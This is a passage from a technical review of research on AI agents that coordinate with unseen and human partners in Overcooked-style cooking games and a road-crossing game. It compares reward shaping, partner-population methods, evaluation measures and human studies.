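| Vote of ten, language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Vote of ten, stratified grid | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Vote of ten, neural network | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |

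The abstract reports improvements of 62% to 119%, which are the gains of the two best selection methods over a vote of ten agents with the same shaping. Voting alone made a large difference. In Random3, it raised the score from a single agent's 20.6 to 67.4, a gain of 227%. Powell and colleagues put the benefit of voting at 40–70% because they calculate it as a percentage of the vote's score rather than the single agent's.

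The comparison with HSP is therefore not a fair test of how to choose rewards. The paper does not describe the HSP agent as ten agents voting together, and the HSP agent alone did about as well as a single TrajeDi agent. Ten HSP agents voting together might have scored much higher.

It is also unclear how much of the remaining gain comes from variety. The neural network's shapings were the least varied, with average weights of 9.6, 9.5 and 9.7 out of 10 for the three events, yet they gave the highest score in two of the three kitchens. Strong stage rewards may simply have trained agents to cook better. Training ten agents with the single best shaping and letting them vote could test this. The neural network and the language model also used 41 earlier training runs, which the stratified grid did not need. The grid was the best method in Random3 and close to the best in Random0_Medium, so it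 looks like the most efficient choice.

Another weakness of the vote is that it counts all ten agents equally with every partner. If six agents act as though the partner will bring onions and four would fetch onions themselves, the six outvote the four even when the partner has ignored the onions all game, unless the six agents' policies respond to that. TALENTS, by contrast, gives more weight to strategies that have predicted the partner's actions well. All the partners in these tests were trained agents, so there is no evidence yet of how the vote would work with people.

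### Letting the person set the weights

An agent trained with HSP has to work out what its partner wants. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, let the person tell it instead. Their method, behaviour shaping, gives the agent extra rewards for certain events and includes the weights on those rewards in what the agent observes:

$$r'_t=R_t+\sum_k \omega_k e_{k,t}$$

$R_t$ is the task reward, which here gives both players 1 point when a soup is delivered. The indicator $e_{k,t}$ is 1 if the agent itself has just performed event $k$. The three events are putting an onion in a pot, putting soup in a dish and delivering it. At the start of each training episode, the program draws new weights for each player from a standard normal distribution.

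With a weight of −1 on delivery, an agent that delivers a soup gains 1 point for the soup and loses 1 for delivering it. If its partner delivers the soup, the agent keeps the full point, so it learns to leave deliveries to the partner. With a weight of 1 on onions, the three onions in a soup are worth 3 points, compared with 1 for serving it. A single network learns all these behaviours because it receives the weights as input and its reward depends on them.

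After training, a person can choose the weights, and the policy responds to them as part of what it observes. In the experiments, people chose from "discourage", "neutral" and "encourage", which correspond to weights of −1, 0 and 1.

#### Playing without the controls

Random weights also give the agent varied partners, because in self-play it trains with a copy of itself that has different weights. McDonald and Gonzalez tested this benefit separately by setting all the weights to 0 and hiding the controls. Fifty-nine people played 45-second rounds with this agent and with an ordinary self-play agent, then said which they preferred.

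Teams delivered significantly more soups with the new agent in four of the five standard kitchens, and most participants preferred it there. The exception was Forced Coordination, where one player passes onions and dishes across a counter and the other does all the cooking and serving. The cook performs all three weighted events, so changing the weights did not produce different ways of passing supplies. The agent played the cook in the experiment and had encountered little variety in the partners who supplied it.

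This is good evidence that varied rewards, even with only three events, can improve on plain self-play when agents play with real people. But self-play is a weak baseline, and the study did not include an agent trained with a partner population.

#### Playing with the controls

In a second experiment, 116 people each played in two kitchens and received a bonus for every dish delivered. Each agent had two settings, one for onions and one for plating and delivering. Participants played three rounds with an agent whose settings they chose, three with an agent whose settings they could see but not change, and three with an agent whose settings were hidden. For the tenth round, they picked which kind of agent to play with.

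Most participants chose the agent they could control, according to a statistical model that accounted for the kitchen, the settings and the scores. After playing, they also rated it 1.39 points higher for enjoyment on a 21-point scale than the agent with hidden settings, with the team's score held constant. One more delivered dish raised enjoyment by 1.23 points, so having control added slightly more enjoyment than an extra dish.

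Seeing the settings explains part of this. People found the controllable agent and the agent with visible, fixed settings equally predictable, and both more predictable than the agent with hidden settings. Control itself made the agent seem more effective, by 0.94 points, and more enjoyable, by 0.83 points. However, when the agent appeared to ignore its settings, its ratings fell more if the participant had chosen them.

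The analysis deliberately removed differences in score, so these ratings do not show that control led to more soup. The settings people chose suggest that it often didn't. In Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, participants tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a willingness to give up some performance for a more predictable partner.

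A simpler explanation for at least some of these choices is that participants may not have known which settings scored best. Two controls with three positions each allow nine combinations, and participants had only three rounds to try them before the final choice. Dividing the work is a reasonable guess in a kitchen with two cooks, whether or not someone cares about predictability. In Forced Coordination, where the agent obviously had to do all the cooking, the vast majority encouraged everything.

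### Who chooses the events

In all these methods, the designer chooses which events can have a weight, which limits the preferences a partner can have. HSP's list for the onion-only kitchens includes no event for walking clockwise, keeping out of someone's way or waiting for a turn. In Coordination Ring, where the direction of travel matters most, differences in direction can arise only by accident during training.

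The range of each weight also matters. In HSP, delivering a soup was worth −10 or 0, so a partner could dislike serving or be indifferent to it, but none particularly wanted to be the one serving. McDonald and Gonzalez allowed both positive and negative weights. Participants in their study could adjust the controls freely, but only the ones provided.

Even with a perfect list of events, a weighted sum cannot represent a taste for variety. Suppose a person has time to make ten soups and would like to make five onion and five tomato. If each onion soup is worth $a$ and each tomato soup $b$, then making $n$ onion soups gives a total of $an+b(10-n)$. This is highest at ten onion soups if $a>b$, highest at ten tomato soups if $b>a$, and the same for every mixture if $a=b$, so no choice of weights makes five of each uniquely best. The designer could add an event such as "a soup of a different kind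 from the last one", but only after realising that somebody might care about it.

Preferences about the partner's conduct are hard to represent for a similar reason. Someone may want help only when they are behind, or may stop cooperating with an agent that has blocked them. Describing these preferences requires events that depend on what both players did earlier, and the lists in these papers contain very few such events.

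Some researchers hope that language models will make the designer's list unnecessary. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that people should describe the behaviour they want in ordinary words and let a language model turn the description into reward code. A sentence can express more than six weights can, but the code still has to calculate the reward from quantities the simulator records, and someone has to check that the reward produces the intended behaviour. In Powell and colleagues' experiments, the language model chose only the weights, because the researchers had already fixed the six features.

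*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well rewards capture a description of a partner. A language model first described different kinds of partner, such as one who specialises in carrying onions to the pot. The researchers then made partners from the same descriptions in two ways. In one, a language model wrote a reward function and reinforcement learning trained a partner on it. In the other, a language model wrote a program that chose the partner's actions directly.

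A model that can interpret images judged whether the partners' play matched their descriptions. On average, partners written as programs matched in 66% of cases and reward-trained partners in 43%. In Overcooked, the figures were 63% and 41%. A program specifies the behaviour directly, whereas a reward-trained partner can get its reward without behaving as described. Agents trained with the programs also scored higher with unfamiliar scripted partners in all four environments.

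About a third of the programs' games still failed to match. The same language model wrote and judged the programs, so it may have missed its own misunderstandings. Teiletche and colleagues did not test their agents with people either. Their descriptions rely on a language model's guesses about how people play instead of the designer's.

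## Coordination with unseen partners and real people

Success with a scripted partner, as in the PopGen tests, does not establish that an agent can work with a person, or even with an agent from another training method. Researchers use "unseen partner" for all of the following:

- An agent from another training run of the same method differs only in its random seed. Success in this test, which is ordinary cross-play, shows that separate runs do not end up with incompatible conventions. The partner may still play nothing like a person.
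- A held-out clone imitates recorded people whose games played no part in the agent's training. Success shows that the agent can cope with those players' average habits, as far as the clone has captured them. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, the test clone for Forced Coordination learned from only 3 games.
- A scripted policy follows rules that a designer wrote, such as leaving onions on the counters. It tests one habit at a time, so a failure is easy to explain, but it covers only the habits the designer thought of.
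- An agent from another method may follow conventions that the first agent's method never produces. Kang and colleagues call this test held-out cross-play. Success makes it less likely that two agents get on only because the same procedure trained both.
- A real person makes mistakes, changes strategy and learns about the agent during play. Success is direct evidence of what the designer wants, though only for people like the participants.

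Any of these partners can also appear in a new layout. An agent that has memorised a route around one kitchen will fail there, however well it understands its partner's behaviour. Success in a new layout therefore shows that the agent has learned something general about sharing a kitchen.

### What the measurements capture

The usual score is the sparse reward that a pair earns in a fixed time, which depends on the partner as well as the agent. *ZSC-Eval* corrects for the partner by dividing this score by what a best response to that partner would earn. An agent that earns 40 points gets 0.5 if the best response would earn 80, and 1 if it would also earn 40. Nobody can calculate this ratio for a real person, because the best possible score with that person is unknown.

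Some researchers also report the gap between self-play and cross-play scores, but a small gap can come from playing equally badly with everyone. In Counter Circuit, the fictitious co-play agents that Kang and colleagues tested scored 103 in self-play and 107 in cross-play. Kang and colleagues' own agents scored 246 and 168, so they had a much larger gap but did better with unseen partners.

Kang and colleagues also count collisions, meaning attempts to move that the other player blocked, and divide them by the number of soups delivered. This ratio partly reflects the score, because a pair that collides six times has 3 collisions per delivery if it delivers two soups but only 2 if it delivers three. To measure fluency, they asked participants after each game to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team". Such ratings can reveal problems that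 don't show up in the score, but participants can misjudge what the agent is doing.

### Building a population of partners

Most current methods prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners by training it with many different ones. Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced one such method, fictitious co-play, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). It trains several self-play agents from different random seeds and saves copies of each one early in training, midway and at the end. A new agent then trains with partners drawn at random from these frozen copies. The different seeds produce agents with different conventions, and the early copies stand in for unskilled players. Kang and colleagues used 10 seeds with 3 copies each, for a total of 30 partners.

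Different seeds can still produce similar partners. Maximum entropy population-based training (MEP) therefore adds a reward for variety while it trains the partners:

$$r_t+\alpha H\big(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average of all the partners' action probabilities, and $H$ is its entropy. Suppose one partner always goes left at a junction and another always goes right. Their average policy is an even split, with entropy $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. Two partners who both choose at random have the same average and get the same bonus, even though they have identical policies. A population can therefore earn the bonus through randomness in each partner's actions as well as through real differences between partners.

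In late 2024, Liang, Chen and colleagues replaced the fixed list of partners with a generative model in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. Their method, GAMMA, trains a variational autoencoder, the kind of network that TALENTS later used, on recordings of trained agents or people. Each point in the model's compressed space corresponds to a way of playing, so sampling new points produces partners that were not in the recordings.

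More partners do not guarantee better coordination. In Kang and colleagues' cross-play tests, GAMMA averaged 153 points over the five standard layouts, while fictitious co-play averaged 224 with less than a third of the training steps.

### Blocking states

Kang and colleagues' method, state-blocked coordination (SBC), makes partners differ by penalising them for approaching chosen states. In each training round, the program picks a small set $\tilde{\mathcal S}$ of states that the agents have visited before and changes the partner's reward to

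$$\tilde R=R-\alpha\sum_{\tilde s\in\tilde{\mathcal S}}\frac{1}{\lVert s_{t+1}-\tilde s\rVert+\epsilon}$$

The penalty grows as the kitchen more closely resembles a blocked state, and $\epsilon$ keeps the penalty finite. A partner that would normally carry onions along the top corridor may learn to use the bottom one instead. The partner's network receives the blocked states as input, so one network can act as many kinds of partner.

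The agent that will work with unseen partners trains without the penalty. Half of its training partners are copies of itself and half are the penalised partners, and it does not learn which states are blocked.

Blocking the only dish dispenser would produce a useless partner. The program therefore estimates $\Delta V(\tilde s)$, the return that the pair loses when $\tilde s$ is blocked, and picks states with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta\Delta V(\tilde s)}$. During training, $\beta$ rises from 0, where every state is equally likely, to 1, where a state that can be blocked with no loss of return is 7.4 times as likely to be picked as one that reduces the return by 2 points.

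In cross-play, SBC scored 316 in Coordination Ring, 168 in Counter Circuit and 160 in Forced Coordination, compared with 175, 107 and 140 for the best other methods. These leads may be somewhat inflated, because Kang and colleagues chose the penalty size and the number of blocked states for each layout after comparing cross-play scores.

The human study is better evidence. Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven methods in each of the five layouts. They were not told which method their partner used, and the order varied between participants. SBC had the highest score in every layout, both with people and with human proxies. Averaged over the layouts, it also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest fluency ratings. SBC uses no human recordings in training, so an agent evidently does not need them to work fairly well with people.

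### New partners in new kitchens

An agent can also meet varied situations by training in many kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues introduced cross-environment cooperation (CEC) in 2025, in which an agent trains by self-play in randomly generated layouts. They found that this helped the agent work with new people, although it had trained only with copies of itself.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* combines this approach with fictitious co-play. The method, cross-environment co-play (CECP), first trains self-play agents in random kitchens and saves early, middle and late copies. A new agent then trains with copies of six of these agents, again in random kitchens. It also learns to predict the kitchen's next state, which requires it to anticipate its partner's action.

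The researchers tested the value of both kinds of variety in a simple foraging game. Two agents move on a grid with two goals and earn a reward only if they both reach the same goal and stay there. All the methods did well with familiar partners and goal positions. When the goals were in new positions, self-play and fictitious co-play failed. CEC handled new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, CEC scored about half as much as CECP.

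In Overcooked, the CECP agent had never trained in any of the five standard kitchens, while most of its competitors had trained separately in each. It still had the highest average score with agents from other training runs and with human proxies. In the study with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, it scored significantly higher than every alternative. Participants also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way.

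These results do not show how much varied partners alone help, because CECP differs from CEC in both its partners and its prediction task. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered CECP's cross-play score. Jha and colleagues had earlier tried combining varied partners with varied kitchens using standard networks, without good results.

CECP's partners were also no more varied than those of its competitors. The researchers measured variety as the entropy of the partners' average policy minus the average of their individual entropies. In the earlier example, this gives 0.693 for the pair in which one partner always goes left and the other always goes right, and 0 for the pair who choose at random. CECP's partners scored 0.30, compared with 0.31 for fictitious co-play, 0.34 for MEP and 0.43 for CoMeDi, another population method. CECP's advantage must therefore come from something other than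 the total variety in its partners' actions.

#### Choosing what to practise next

CECP draws its kitchens at random, but an automatic curriculum chooses practice based on what the agent still does badly. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to kitchen layouts. A common rule favours layouts where the agent's score falls furthest below what is possible. If a good pair can score 100 points in a kitchen and the agent's pair scores 30, the shortfall is 70, so the agent practises more in that kitchen. If nobody can reach the pot, the shortfall is zero and the rule does not favour that kitchen.

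A partner makes the shortfall harder to estimate. An agent may earn 30 points because it plays badly or because its partner is blocking the pot. The program would need the score that a best response to that partner could earn in that kitchen.

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead applies a curriculum to partners. Its method searches a generative model for partners with whom the agent does poorly. The model stays frozen during the search, which prevents the method from producing partners who simply sabotage the game.

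### Learning about a partner from earlier games

*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent use recordings of its previous games with the same partner. CooT, or Coordination Transformer, is a network of the kind used in language models, trained on data from 36 pairs of agents. In each pair, one agent had its own preferences, mostly produced as in Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), and the other had learned the best response to it. The network receives five of a pair's recorded games and a separately chosen kitchen state, and learns to predict what the best-responding agent would do in that state. Because the state does not continue the recordings, the network has to use them to infer what kind of partner it has.

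CooT starts with no recordings of a new partner. It adds each game as it finishes and keeps the latest five, without further training, so only the first game is zero-shot. In Coordination Ring, CooT averaged 29.6 points in the first game, about the same as GAMMA's 29.8, and 41.1 over the first ten games. In Counter Circuit, it already led in the first game, 21.3 to 9.6.

CooT can also adapt to a change of partner, but slowly. After a switch to a partner with different preferences, it took one to six games to reach its normal score with that partner. In CooT's human study, six games lasted about four minutes. TALENTS, which updates its beliefs after each of the partner's actions, can respond within a game.

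#### How much did stage rewards contribute?

Wang and colleagues also trained HSP and MEP agents with and without stage rewards, which provides unusually direct evidence of how shaping affects play with new partners. Each cell for these two methods gives the score without stage rewards, then the score with them. The test partners were 10 agents with hidden preferences (15 in the kitchen with several recipes), and each game lasted 200 steps.

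| Layout | MEP: without / with | HSP: without / with | CooT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 5 / 40 | 10 / 41 | 38 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 6 / 17 | −2 / 29 | 46 |
| Counter Circuit | 2 / 2 | 8 / 21 | 28 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 134 / 127 | 131 / 134 | 129 |
| Bothway Coordination | 13 / 23 | 42 / 55 | 102 |

(Bothway Coordination is a version of Forced Coordination in which both players can reach the onions and pots. Wrong soups lose points in the kitchen with several recipes, so scores there can be negative.)

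In Coordination Ring, stage rewards raised the scores of HSP and MEP by more than 30 points each. Once HSP and MEP had these rewards, all three methods scored within 3 points of each other, so stage rewards mattered far more there than the choice of method. In Asymmetric Advantages, where agents can learn the task without help, stage rewards made almost no difference. This suggests that stage rewards helped mainly by teaching agents to cook, which an agent needs to do with any partner.

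MEP scored only about 2 points in Counter Circuit, with or without shaping. HSP's gain from shaping in Bothway Coordination is uncertain because its scores without stage rewards varied by 37 points between training runs. All these agents trained for 10 million steps, and longer training might have narrowed the differences.

Wang and colleagues consider the comparison with CooT conservative because CooT itself uses no stage rewards. But CooT imitates agents that had learned to cook through reinforcement learning. If those agents trained with stage rewards, CooT benefited from the rewards indirectly.

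### When people change the ranking

Wang and colleagues then asked 36 people to play eight games in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring. One was a behaviour-cloned agent that imitated the same best-responding agents that CooT did but saw only the current state. The table compares results with human and artificial partners.

| Agent | Score with artificial partners | Score with people | Participants who preferred it |
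|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 | 18 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 | 8 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 40.5 | 5 |
| Behaviour cloning | 26.2 | 51.0 | 5 |

HSP ranked first with artificial partners but last with people. Behaviour cloning beat it by half a soup per game with people, despite ranking last with the artificial partners. Behaviour cloning also ranked last with two other sets of artificial partners, so an unlucky choice of partners doesn't fully explain the reversal. CooT beat MEP with people by only about half a soup per game, so the participants' preference for CooT is clearer evidence in its favour than its score.

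Kang and colleagues' results contain a similar reversal. The table compares each method's average cross-play score over the five layouts with its average number of deliveries in games with people. E3T trains an agent with a partner whose actions are partly random.

| Method | Cross-play score | Deliveries per game with people |
|---|---|---|
| SBC | 279 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 224 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
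| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
| MEP | 108 | 2.1 |

Fictitious co-play was second in cross-play, but E3T and MEP delivered more soups with people. The delivery counts may include only the agent's own deliveries and so miss soups that the person served. Even so, the difference between E3T and fictitious co-play is large.

Cross-play may have been unfair to E3T and MEP because an agent's score also depends on its partner. MEP agents averaged 64 points together in Asymmetric Advantages, where self-play agents scored 499. An MEP agent could score higher with a competent human partner. Kang and colleagues also gave MEP a population of 4 partners, compared with 30 for fictitious co-play, so the table does not show which method is better in general.

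In each of these studies, the new method performed best with human partners. Tests with artificial partners were much less reliable for ranking the older methods. HSP's large lead with a scripted partner that cooked tomatoes also disappeared when people played. A small lead with artificial partners is therefore a poor reason to choose one method over another.

### Human habits or unfamiliar situations?

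Varied partners could help by teaching an agent how people tend to behave, or simply by giving it practice in more situations. Carroll and colleagues' 2019 experiments did not settle which explanation is right.

While developing OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues tested the second explanation by adding situations that an unfamiliar partner might create to self-play training. Separately trained agents then coordinated well in the standard kitchens, with no human-like partner involved. The researchers therefore attribute most of the loss in cross-play to unfamiliar states. OvercookedV2 adds randomness and gives the players different information, so practice in more situations is less likely to be enough there.

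CEC's success with people fits this explanation, since random kitchens also give an agent practice in many situations. The foraging game shows the limits of this explanation, because an agent may know how to reach either goal from anywhere on the grid and still not know which one its partner will choose. *ZSC-Eval* creates the same difficulty, because its test partners have hidden preferences that call for different responses.

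An agent can learn the wrong behaviour for real people if its training partners act differently from them. Suppose an agent meets a partner in a corridor. Stepping aside delays the agent by 2 steps. Standing still causes no delay if the partner gives way, but a delay of 6 steps if the partner doesn't. If partners give way with probability $p$, standing still delays the agent by $6(1-p)$ steps on average, so it is better when $p$ exceeds 2/3. An agent whose training partners gave way half the time will learn to step aside. If real people give way 80% of the time, standing still would delay it by only 1.2 steps on average, but more practice with the same training partners would not correct the mistake.

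Wider practice can therefore teach an agent what happens in unfamiliar situations, but the agent needs information about people to predict what they will do. It can get some of that information by watching its current partner. The CECP agent predicted people's movements better than chance, and its estimate of their skill loosely matched their reported experience with the game. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was skilled, predicting that the partner would add another. With a weaker partner, it tended to put the onion in a pot that needed only one more.

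The kind of partner variety matters too. When Kang and colleagues blocked states at random, without avoiding the essential ones, SBC's average cross-play score fell from 279 to 239. Random blocking exposes the agent to more partners who cannot do the task, which seems less useful than practice with competent partners who do it differently.

On this evidence, unfamiliar situations explain much of the failure in the standard kitchens. SBC and CECP show that an agent can get better at coordinating with people even without human recordings. Neither study compared the same population with and without recordings, so it is still unknown whether they would improve these agents further.

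#### What this means for exploration rewards

BCR-DRL gained little with unseen partners in Coordination Ring, where self-play agents lose the most points in cross-play. If unfamiliar situations are the main problem, an exploration reward should help with unseen partners, especially in this layout. One possible reason for the small gain is that BCR-DRL's rewards vary only the agent's actions. If the clone never waits in the doorway, the agent gets no practice at passing someone who does. E3T adds randomness to the partner's actions, which may be why it did well with people. BCR-DRL also removes its exploration rewards partway through training, after which the agent may stop visiting unusual states and forget how to handle them.

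If the main problem is that the agent lacks knowledge of human habits, an exploration reward can only help it find a better response to its human clone. Any benefit with people would then depend on how accurately the clone imitates them.

A direct test would record the situations that arise when BCR-DRL and PPO_BC agents play with people, then check how many resemble situations from each agent's training. If exploration helps by exposing the agent to a wider range of situations during training, BCR-DRL's training should cover more of the recorded situations, and its advantage should be greatest in the ones covered.

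Existing evidence on a different exploration reward is discouraging. PACE rewards an agent for interacting in ways that help a classifier identify its partner. Wang and colleagues built a version of HSP with a network that summarises earlier games, then added PACE's classifier and reward. The average score fell from 40 to 36, compared with 56 for ordinary HSP. Because they added the classifier and the reward together, the drop cannot be attributed to the reward alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that training all the parts at once made learning unstable.

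### People adapt too

A score can rise over several games because the person is learning to work around the agent, so the rise does not prove that the agent is adapting. The artificial partners in Wang and colleagues' tests had fixed preferences and never reacted to the agent, whereas the human participants had eight games to learn each agent's habits. Randomising the order of the agents spreads the benefit of practice among them, but it does not show whether the person or the agent adapted within those eight games.

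The participants' comments show that people can easily confuse the two. Nine described CooT as adapting to them, and three said the same of the behaviour-cloned agent, including one who wrote that it learned very fast. That agent chose its actions from the current state alone, so it could not have learned anything about its partner. The participants may have noticed the effects of their own learning.

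An agent that cannot adapt is therefore a useful control. Suppose the score with the behaviour-cloned agent rises from 40 to 60 over eight games, while the score with CooT rises from 45 to 75. If people improve equally with both agents, their improvement accounts for 20 points of CooT's 30-point rise, and only the other 10 are evidence that CooT adapted. People may not improve equally, however, since an agent with predictable habits may be easier to learn.

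Human adaptation can also hide differences between agents. People may do more of the work to compensate for a weak partner, or give way to one that does not yield to avoid losing time. This could help explain why behaviour cloning did so much better with people than with artificial partners. Collisions and ratings can reveal some of this effort, but collision counts miss it when a person has learned to keep out of the agent's way.

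### Social norms at a crossing

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied adaptation outside Overcooked. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and each can speed up or slow down as they approach a crossing. Both start with 50 points and lose points for time spent changing speed. The first to cross gains 50. If they collide, both scores drop to zero, and then the vehicle loses 100 points and the pedestrian 150. Unlike in Overcooked, the players have separate rewards, but both benefit from settling quickly who goes first.

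Ninety-six people took part in 3,456 interactions with one another without knowing whether their partner was a person or a program. Yang and colleagues compared the successful and unsuccessful interactions and identified three principles.

The first, outcome predictability, means that both players can soon tell how the encounter will end. The researchers trained a network to predict the outcome from moment to moment and measured the entropy of its predictions. If the network gives equal probability to three outcomes (either player crossing first, or a collision), the entropy is $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats. If it gives one outcome a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, the entropy is 0.39 nats. Entropy fell early in the best interactions but stayed high until late in those that ended in a collision.

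Value alignment means that one player claims priority while the other yields. The researchers represented each player's concern for the other as an angle, from 0° (completely selfish) to 90° (completely altruistic). In good interactions, the two angles soon added up to about 90°. The sum was lower when both players raced and higher when both held back.

The last principle, advantage awareness, means that the player with the better starting position or speed usually goes first. When neither had an advantage, the vehicle went first more often. An agent could learn this convention from human data but not from the layout of the crossing.

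Yang and colleagues first tested five language models on 6,924 moments from the recorded games. A model replaced one player and chose the next action while the other player's recorded movements stayed the same. This keeps human adaptation out of the comparison, but the test can't capture how the other player would have reacted to the model's choice. A network trained on human games estimated the chance of a collision.

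Given only a description of the task, three of the models had a higher estimated collision risk than people and were no more likely to cross first. Asking the models to infer the other player's intention did not significantly help, and telling them to put safety first made them too cautious. With the three principles added to the instructions, the same three models had a lower collision risk than people and crossed first about as often.

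The researchers then trained smaller, faster policies from the language models' behaviour and tested them live with people, who could now react. The agent that used the principles scored nearly four times as much in total as the baseline strategy and 43% more than human pairs.

The fourfold figure should be interpreted carefully because each collision loses so many points. If a pair earns 130 points for crossing safely, loses 250 for colliding, and collides in 25% of games, it averages 35 points. Preventing every collision would raise the average to 130, or 3.7 times as much, even though three-quarters of the games were already safe.

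The comparison with human pairs is harder to dismiss. Yang and colleagues used human data to identify what distinguished good coordination from bad, and the resulting agent did better than the people it learned from. This suggests that human data can be useful for more than imitation, since an agent that copied the average participant would also have copied the hesitations and collisions.
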